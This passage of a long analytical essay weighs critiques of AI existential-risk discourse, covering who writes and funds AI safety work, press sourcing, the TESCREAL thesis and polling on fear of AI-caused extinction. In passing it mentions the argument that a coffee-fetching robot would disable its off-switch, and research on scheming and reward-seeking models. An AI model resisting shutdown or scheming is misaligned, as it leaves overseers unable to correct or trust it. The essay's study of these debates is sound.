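Scholars have studied the debate's journals as well as its open letters. Bareis and colleagues, who found that human-like pictures of AI prevail in the peer-reviewed work on existential risk, also examined who was writing it. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items, or 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the researchers examined each of the 81.

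They did not count men and women, but they describe the people who write these papers as mostly computer scientists and engineers, with Bostrom as the philosopher everyone refers to. However, several of the papers they discuss at greatest length are by philosophers, such as Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and David Thorstad, who argues that the growth models behind such forecasts leave out physical limits.

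Two of their findings bear on the critique. The first is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, electricity, money or politics that any real AI depends on. They instead describe AI as an agent whose abilities simply grow. Bareis and colleagues connect this omission to the shortage of social scientists among the authors, which seems plausible. A reader can check the omission itself by looking for any mention of chip supply in a paper. It is a different charge from projection, because an engineer who forgets about power stations has made an error about the world, whatever he feels about his own status.

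They also found that estimates of probability are very common. They think such numbers make speculation seem precise and turn the people who offer them into experts. This criticism is often fair. Alexey Turchin proposes 5% as the highest acceptable risk for a given period, and it is not obvious why the limit should be 5% rather than 2% or 10%. But not all the numbers are alarming. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini suggest that a certain way of building AI from language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. A number also gives opponents something to attack, which is roughly what Thorstad did with the growth models.

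Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that should take priority in policy. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since a badly argued literature can still be about something real. They acknowledge that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and that critics of the idea seem to publish outside the two databases they searched. The search also predates nearly all the experiments on scheming and reward-seeking in real models.

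Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, looked at how the field reproduces itself. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. (Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.) They examined four places where this happens:

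- web forums and career advice, which bring people in;
- forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive;
- safety research itself;
- prize competitions, which reward work on the questions the community cares about.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, these activities reinforce one another, and members then carry the shared outlook into companies, universities and government offices.

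This is a better explanation than most critics offer of how a small group's concerns might spread. A student reads a forum, gets advice from someone who met their colleagues there, enters a competition that the same people judge, and takes a job with one of them. None of this requires anyone to hide a motive. People who find the premises silly will probably drop out early, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence that the premises are right than it looks.

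Students of economics or AI ethics can also learn from people who already share a view about which questions matter. Roytburg and Miller's finding that the great majority of co-authorships stay within safety or within ethics applies to both fields. To show that this selection has led AI safety into error, a critic would need to identify a claim that insiders accept but competent outsiders reject after looking at the evidence.

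### The newspapers

Most people meet the debate in the press. For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) studied British newspapers from the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. She found 423 articles in a database search and judged 196 of them, from 33 newspapers, to be relevant. The number of relevant articles rose to a peak in May 2023.

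Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. She then chose five for close reading, from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and The Herald in Scotland. Even these gave little space to how AI might cause a catastrophe. Typically the journalist quoted somebody important on the danger and then moved on to jobs, China or disinformation.

All the sources in the five articles were men from rich Western countries, and one of the few women mentioned appeared because somebody had misused her picture. Horváthová takes this as a sign that men have captured the discussion.

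Five articles are a small sample, and she picked them for variety, so they don't show what the other 191 are like. She also says that she is left-wing and opposes the focus on distant dangers. By her own account, the novelist Stephen Marche dismisses the idea of an apocalypse altogether in the Guardian article, and the Oxford professors John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt argue in the Times article that humans are still in control. If articles that play down the danger quote only men, just as the alarming ones do, the sex of the sources can't explain why some articles are alarming.

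The Daily Mail and Independent articles together name seven well-known technologists, all men: Musk, Wozniak, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. To judge how surprising an all-male list is, we can compare it with seven names drawn at random.

- From a hat of American AI authors, 72% of them men, all seven would be men about 10% of the time (0.72 multiplied by itself seven times).
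- From a hat of technical executives at AI companies, 87% of them men, it would happen about 38% of the time.

Journalists call people whose names readers know, mostly founders, company heads and prizewinners, rather than choosing sources at random. But the calculation suggests that the press's preference for bosses explains much of the shortage of women among the people it quotes, and that interviewing more staff researchers would bring in more women even if editors never considered a source's sex.

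A larger study, cited by Horváthová, supports this reading. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed British coverage of AI in the first eight months of 2018, long before ChatGPT. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. More than half of the articles were about products, so the press gives company heads space to promote what they sell as well as to talk about extinction.

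This is probably the best-supported part of the case about who gets heard. It concerns occupation more than sex, and it doesn't imply a bias towards fear, because an industry source is at least as likely to be promoting a chatbot as warning against one.

### A quarrel between company heads

An episode from November 2026 shows how few people can sustain a debate this large. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

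Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He argued that an AI driving a car is completing a task, which is different from governing a society. Axios stood by its story.

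Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the hard cases open. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task, but it is also doing a bit of governing. That seems to be a question for doctors, patients and legislators. But this exchange illustrates well the critique's complaint about who gets to speak. The named speakers were three rich men at competing companies, each with a commercial reason to look more trustworthy than the other two, and the employees who had started the argument were anonymous.

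The quarrel is much weaker as an illustration of projection. The three men were alike in wealth and occupation, but they did not take the same public position. They were arguing about whether people might give power away, which could happen even if the machine didn't want any.

### Alarmed women and unworried men

Women have been prominent in AI safety for years. Katja Grace led the survey of AI researchers that several of Bareis and colleagues' 81 papers rely on. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone wrote one of the papers that cite the survey, on early warning signs of dangerous progress. Beth Barnes founded METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Anca Dragan co-invented the off-switch game and went on to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. These women helped build the case for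 AI risk and the tools for testing it, so the case can't depend on its makers being men, though a few examples don't make the field balanced.

The men who dismiss the danger, including Brooks, LeCun and Zuckerberg, are no more varied than the men who fear it. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto rejecting what he sees as a victim's attitude to technology. "We are not victims, we are conquerors," he wrote. He fits DAME's complaint that pundits can imagine only conquering AI or giving in to it, but he is enthusiastic about AI. If a taste for conquest can make one man afraid of AI and another impatient for more of it, it doesn't predict much about a person's view of the risk.

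A third camp says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Many of its best-known members are women, including Crawford, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, which supports the critics' argument better than anything in the workforce statistics. But sex is not the only difference between these women and Hinton or Yudkowsky. Several of them made their names by studying bias or the social effects of technology, and people who have spent years on a problem tend to think it important, including those on Hinton's side.

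It would help to compare the percentages of men and women who fear an AI takeover, rather than count how many of those who fear one are men. Suppose that 720 of 1,000 AI researchers are men, and that 40% of each sex fears a takeover. Then 288 men and 112 women are afraid, so 72% of those who are afraid are men, even though men are no more likely than women to be afraid. Now suppose that 50% of the men and 15% of the women are afraid. Then 360 men and 42 women are afraid, so about 90% are men, and the critics would have a difference between the sexes to explain. A list of signatories would look very male in both cases, so somebody has to ask the people who didn't sign to find out which is true.

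## Who pays for the debate

A handful of very rich donors provide most of the money for the forums, prizes and jobs that bring people into AI safety. Critics suspect that the subject gets more attention than it deserves because of this money. Donors publish a good deal about their giving, so this part of the critique is easier to check than the part about motives.

### The largest donors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives far more than anyone else. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and recruitment in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. *2025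 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at more than $1 billion, so about a third went to AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to found Skype, has given for longer than most donors. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its advisers estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to trust each adviser. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants for 2025. The largest, $2.0 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Policy Institute and MIRI were each due to get about $1.6 million.

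Tallinn's fund also asked three advisers to look for projects on fairness, which is closer to what the critics want. They recommended $1.8 million, less than the fund had expected, while three advisers on freedom recommended $14 million. The fund warns that advisers often recommended projects outside their subjects, so the gap may have little to do with fairness itself. One grant, $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, came entirely from the fairness advisers.

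The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each big funder spends on AI safety. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences spends money from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
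| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Many of these figures are guesses based on public information, and some money may be counted twice. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes a wider range of grants. By these figures, Coefficient supplied three quarters of the six funders' total in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026.

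The critics are right that much of the money for AI safety comes from a few fortunes, mostly made in technology. Their description is less accurate about the donors' sex, since Tuna started Good Ventures with Moskovitz, and Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, depends on even fewer donors. According to its *Finances*, Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants soon after it began in 2014. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made an unconditional gift in 2021 and has no say in the institute's decisions. Jaan Tallinn, another past donor, is one of its five directors.

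The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. A single donor provided 99% of its revenue. That donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The institute says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so the foundation's money may have originally come from Buterin.

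Although the institute has received more than 1,800 donations, almost all of its money comes from one source. This gives that source a great deal of potential power, but it also frees the institute from having to please the industry. The institute refuses money from big technology companies and from anyone trying to build general AI, including Anthropic and Musk's own company.

### Governments and companies

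Britain has the best-funded public body that tests advanced AI. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, as Mint's *AI oversight* reports.

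Some of the British money comes from the companies whose products the AI Security Institute tests. The institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI do what people intend, has £27 million for 60 projects and future rounds. The institute names Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company that helps to pay for research has an interest in which questions the researchers ask, though it doesn't necessarily control the results.

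The OpenAI Foundation has a sharper conflict of interest. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and has promised at least $1 billion in 2026, across all its causes. If one of its grants helped bring about a law that cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion, about 50 times the bulletin's estimate of its spending on AI safety this year. That could affect which proposals look attractive to people at the foundation, even if none of them are cynical.

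Even larger sums may come from Anthropic. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion when the company went public at $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 200 times what the bulletin's six large funders gave to AI safety in 2025. But the founders may spend it slowly and on other causes, and many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

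Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains why effective altruists expect a share of the money. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 of the company's employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined.

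### Money on other sides

Funding for AI safety is small compared with what AI companies spend. Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion in the year before its flotation, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. The six funders' total for 2025 is less than 5% of that. The comparison is rough, because operating expenses include far more than research, and some of Anthropic's research is on safety. But if money decides what people believe about AI, the companies' spending should have more influence than the safety funders'.

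Companies and investors also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk's company xAI went to court when Colorado proposed making companies test AI for bias in areas such as hiring and housing, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Legislators then weakened the bill substantially, according to *Gender, Power, and AI*, the Clayman Institute's account of a 2026 panel at Stanford.

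Foundations concerned with discrimination and corporate power also fund the debate, but with less money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for the Humanity AI programme. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. In Europe, 17 funders supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 2025, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*. More than half of the grantees work on social or environmental justice, and some take legal action against harmful uses of AI.

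At the Stanford panel, Catherine D'Ignazio, who directs the Data + Feminism Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how a lack of money can leave a subject undocumented. Producing data takes investment, she said, and people don't always care to know more about violence against women, deaths in childbirth, evictions or homelessness. AI systems then learn from the data that somebody paid for. She was talking more about data than research grants, but the two are connected, because a feminist researcher who wants to count killings of women may first have to build the records herself.

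D'Ignazio doubts that a grant for "feminist AI" would solve this, because she thinks feminist AI is impossible while a few companies control the computing power and the data. She would start by changing who owns these resources. Meanwhile, she sees promise in small projects, such as her lab's work with an activist group that researches killings of women in Latin America. A funder who agreed with her would look for projects very unlike those on Tallinn's list.

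### How money could shape the story

The simplest way for a donor to change a debate without asking anyone to lie is to make some questions more rewarding to study than others. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Some of those mathematicians would presumably never have considered the subject otherwise.

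Researchers may hardly notice where their money comes from. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript of a podcast in which Shazeda Ahmed says that the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, sometimes paid computer science professors to skip a term's teaching, and that they treated the money as an ordinary grant. This is good evidence that donors can choose topics but no evidence that they can choose results, because a professor who has time to study AI risk can still conclude that the risk is small.

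Funding affects careers in much the same way. Coefficient encourages groups to pay higher salaries so they can compete for talent, and sends newcomers to courses and a job board. It gives the research group Redwood more than $70 million over two years. A young researcher who finds AI takeover implausible can't easily get one of those salaries, which gives doubters one more reason to leave the field early. No feminist institute has $70 million to spend, but one that did would discourage researchers who doubted its views in the same way.

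In government, the usual route is a fellowship that places somebody in a politician's office. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, says on the podcast that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He asks what other views Congress might have heard without them. Fellows can suggest witnesses and draft questions, so this could matter a great deal. But his figure measures only spending, and nobody seems to have compared the actions of offices with and without such fellows.

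Funders pay for journalism as well. Tallinn's 2025 list includes $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Transformer's article on Anthropic's future donors discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. The article still described family and social ties that Coefficient might have preferred to keep quiet. Any subtler effects of the funding would show only in a comparison of many articles, ideally by the same journalists before and after they got a grant. The OpenAI Foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 non-profits, with community journalism as one of three priorities, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The recipients can use any company's AI, or none.

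None of these routes can explain where the fear began. Bostrom proposed the paper-clip machine in 2003 and Yudkowsky wrote his warning about bug-eyed monsters in 2008, but Tuna and Moskovitz did not start Good Ventures until 2011. Money may explain why the idea grew, but cause and effect run both ways, because Coefficient says it is giving more, largely in response to rapid progress in AI.

The community grew after the fall of Bankman-Fried in 2022, although Ahmed and her co-authors had wondered whether it might dissolve within a year. It evidently didn't depend on any one fortune, but this was only a rough test, because other donors remained and ChatGPT had just appeared.

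### Seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the money follows a creed. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that a bundle of seven ideologies drives the race to build general AI. Torres made up the acronym TESCREAL from their initials:

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to improve human bodies and minds.
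- **Extropianism** is a mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superintelligence to bring a sudden break in history.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.
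- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the seven.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by deciding who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists kept the goal of a superior human but replaced breeding with technology, and that the builders of general AI now want to create a superior being outright.

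Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, disagrees with Chiang about what drives the companies. Torres says on the podcast that profit explains why an oil company drills, but at most about half of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft put in billions because they expect a return. The founders of DeepMind started the company because they already believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history, leading either to utopia or, by default, to extinction. Torres says AI safety came out of the same movement, so the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction are parts of the same belief.

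A good deal of evidence supports the critics' claim that the same people pay for both halves of the debate. Musk co-founded OpenAI, founded xAI and paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grants. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences pays for research that speeds up AI as well as research on its dangers. But a shared creed is only one explanation. Anyone who thinks AI will soon be immensely powerful has reason both to own some of it and to fear it, whether or not they share that creed.

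### Replies to the thesis

Ozy Brennan, replying to Gebru and Torres in the magazine Asterisk in 2024, objected that the label lumps together people who disagree about many things. The funders' records support this. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, refuses the companies' money and no longer agrees with the company heads who signed a milder warning in 2023. Roughly two thirds of Coefficient's giving in 2025 went to other causes, and it is expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a movement that wants to replace humanity.

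Gebru and Torres can answer that rivals often share assumptions, just as competing oil companies may agree that the world needs oil. Here the shared assumption is that superintelligence is possible and would matter enormously. But that is a factual claim that people can hold without wanting to improve the human stock, and calling it an ideology doesn't help anyone decide whether it is true.

The argument from eugenics has a similar weakness. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect discrimination in hiring software. Nobody thinks those researchers share his views. To show that an old idea still shapes a new one, a critic has to find evidence of the old idea in what people say or do now.

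Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, tries to do this in Bostrom's case. In a 1996 email to an extropian mailing list, Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than Black people. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, in his paper on existential risks. He apologised for the email in 2023, but Grba complains that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom's own words are much better evidence than Huxley's presidency. They bear on his judgment and on how comfortable Black researchers might feel in the field he helped to found. They don't affect the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off-switch, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about race.

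Grba lists fewer doctrines than Torres: transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most well-being across all times and places. Together they can justify spending almost anything on a remote danger. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a future that would contain 10,000 trillion people. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10 million lives saved, more than almost any hospital could save. Grba objects that nobody knows either number, and that the result depends heavily on whose idea of a good future is used.

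That objection to the calculation is fair, but most of the new money doesn't depend on that calculation. Coefficient says it is hurrying because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. If so, the people in danger are alive today, and even donors who don't care about distant generations have the same reason to give. Grba acknowledges that views vary within both effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and he draws many of his criticisms from people who work on such risks.

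Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, say reviewers at computing conferences had discouraged papers that "name power", so the two editors collected some of these papers, including Gebru and Torres's, in a special issue. The contributors reviewed one another's work. That may have been the only way to get the papers published, but Ahmed criticized AI safety for something similar, saying its members mostly listen to one another.

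### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics argue that companies warn about AI in order to sell it. Warnings may also bring rules that keep competitors out. Grba says leading companies argue that only established developers with strong internal controls should get a licence to build general AI. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would owe twice its revenue. Anthropic would owe less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue, which was running at nearly $4.5 billion a year in July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025).

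Anthropic attracts this suspicion more than most. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that critics accuse the company of using safety to consolidate power and raise its valuation. Its record is mixed. In 2025 it lobbied against a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which annoyed the Trump administration and left Anthropic exposed to state laws. This is hard to explain as a commercial strategy. Amodei has also called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly rebuked him for it. Those limits might make the world safer, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his position is consistent with either safety or commercial motives.

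The charge fails more clearly against the groups that donors fund. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode sponsored a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. The bill largely spared start-ups and applied mainly to the largest companies, whereas a scheme to keep out competitors would do the reverse. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode.

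Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto, several of which could reduce the value of the companies he invested in. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) claims some credit for the European Union's AI law and calls the industry's voluntary promises inadequate. As an advocacy group, the institute has a reason to exaggerate its influence on the law, but little reason to invent its opposition to the companies.

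The charge holds up best for the kinds of safety that companies are willing to pay for. Testing and research let a company go on building, and a good result from a government tester is useful to show customers. None of the big developers has offered to pay for a campaign to ban superintelligence. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British industry body techUK, welcomes the extra money for the AI Security Institute because techUK had asked for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in access to their models for a British programme on biological threats, which will also make officials more familiar with their products.

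## Who is afraid of AI, and whether one fear crowds out others

If affluent Western men fear AI because of who they are, then women, poorer people and people outside the West should fear it less. Cave's account, in which the fear comes from losing rank to a cleverer machine, implies much the same. Existing polls allow only a rough check of this prediction, because most measure how people feel about AI in general, and someone who dislikes chatbots in schools may not expect a machine to seize power.

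### General unease

Women are more uneasy about AI than men are. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Its report, *The gender gap in AI* (2026), found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative effect, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. Women were also more likely to think that AI is advancing too quickly (68% of women and 58% of men).

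British women are also more negative about AI than British men. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April, and its summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, reports that 41% of the public are afraid of AI. Only 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 44% disagreed. The survey found a gap between the sexes even among students, who are much more positive about AI than the general public.

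Richer Americans were less likely to expect AI to harm society in the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), at 33% of people with upper incomes compared with 40% of people with lower incomes. Race doesn't fit this pattern, because white adults were the most likely to expect harm (43%), ahead of Hispanic (36%), Black (35%) and Asian adults (24%).

CBS News (2026) found that men and women were equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, at 65% each.

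The prediction holds up best in comparisons between countries. In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. But that may be because people in those countries expect more benefit from AI, and the question was about daily life, which has little to do with an AI takeover.

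### Fear of extinction

Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 45% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov also asked them whether they expected AI's effects on society to be positive or negative, so the two kinds of worry can be compared.

| Group | Expect negative effects on society | Concerned about extinction | Very concerned about extinction | Not concerned about extinction |
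|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 45% | 16% | 40% |
| Women | 50% | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| White | 48% | 43% | 14% | 41% |
| Black | 30% | 45% | 25% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 47% | 49% | 22% | 32% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 37% | 43% | 15% | 46% |
| No college degree | 48% | 46% | 20% | 32% |
| College degree | 40% | 43% | 14% | 48% |

In the poll, men and women were almost equally afraid of extinction. Poorer people were slightly more afraid than richer people, and Black and Hispanic respondents were much more likely than white ones to be very concerned. The poll included only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents, so their figures are imprecise, and with about 550 men and 550 women, it could easily miss a real gap of several points between the sexes. Even so, the results don't suggest that the fear is concentrated among prosperous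 white men. Prosperous and educated people differed from others mainly in being more likely to say they were not concerned, partly because fewer of them were unsure.

A critic could still use the first two columns to argue that extinction makes up a larger share of men's worries than of women's, since women are more worried than men about AI's effect on society but no more worried about extinction. This claim is much weaker than the original one, and it is more about priorities than about who is afraid.

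The wording of the question also matters. People can be "concerned" about something because they think it likely or because it would be terrible. In May and June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction from AI was, and 27% called it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This is far below YouGov's 45%, although the two polls covered slightly different populations.

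Few polls ask specifically about loss of control. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) comes close, reporting the share of women among the people who named each risk on a list. Of the 1,400 people who named the loss of human agency, 50.5% were women. Women made up 54% of those who named job losses but only 46% of those who named bias. Men in this survey therefore named bias slightly more often than women did, although critics often treat bias as the concern of people whom the technology industry ignores, and loss of control as the concern of the men who run it.

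Working in technology seems to make little difference to how many people fear extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, found that 41% of Americans were concerned about extinction caused by any technology, not just AI, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. That group includes help-desk staff as well as founders, and no ordinary poll reaches enough billionaires to measure their views.

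There is less evidence about AI researchers. Pew Research Center says its survey of AI experts showed the same general pattern, with women viewing AI more negatively than men. That is the opposite of what the critique would predict, but it again concerns AI in general. There seems to be no comparison of male and female researchers' fear of takeover, which is the evidence the critique needs most.

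### The white male effect

Researchers who study risk would have expected most of this. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the danger to health from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides and medical X-rays. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women, non-white men and non-white women, whose ratings were much closer to one another. The pattern became known as the white male effect.

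The low average among white men came from about 30% of them, who rated the risks extremely low. These men had more education and higher incomes than the others, held more conservative views, and placed more trust in experts and institutions. Flynn and his co-authors suggested that white men see less risk in the world because they build, run and profit from so much of it. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that people dismiss a danger when admitting it would threaten the activities that give them their standing.

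Under either explanation, a rich man who builds AI would be especially likely to dismiss its dangers. Zuckerberg fits this pattern, as does Marc Andreessen, the investor who wrote that "we are conquerors". Musk and Hinton are the exceptions, and anyone who attributes their fear to their wealth, race and sex has to explain why the same traits usually have the opposite effect.

One answer, based on Cave's account, is that pesticides and nuclear waste mostly threatened other people, whereas a machine cleverer than executives threatens the executives themselves. This could be true of a few men at the top. But if it were true of privileged people more broadly, we would expect graduates and people with high family incomes to be more afraid of extinction from AI. In YouGov's figures, they are slightly less afraid of it than everyone else.

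The effect also fits only part of the data on AI. As it predicts, men and richer people are less uneasy about AI than others, but white Americans are more negative about AI's impact on society than Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans. Pew doesn't publish separate figures for white men, so it is unclear whether white women account for the difference.

### How the fear could have spread

None of this shows that the public reached its opinion independently. A few well-known men could have started a fear that is now widely shared, and polls taken after years of headlines would show the same results.

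News seems to affect this fear, which has fallen and risen again since 2023. That year, when the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults the same question and found that 46% were concerned. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and YouGov (2025) recorded a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. By April 2026 the figure had reached 45%. A fear rooted in people's character or social position would be unlikely to fall ten points and return within three years. But AI also improved a great deal in that time, so people may have been responding to the technology as well as to the warnings.

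In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. One would expect this gap if the fear spread through articles and podcasts about AI, but also if the evidence for danger were good and some people had read it.

If the fear did spread this way, the projection critique could explain only the fears of the few people who started the story. Everyone else's fear would depend on who gets media coverage. A nurse in Ohio who worries about AI because she heard Hinton on the radio is trusting a Nobel Prize winner rather than projecting.

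The public has limited trust in the makers of AI. In the CBS poll, 78% of Americans said that AI companies are encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, with almost no difference between men and women. Many people evidently suspect the companies and also fear AI itself.

### What the warnings are supposed to displace

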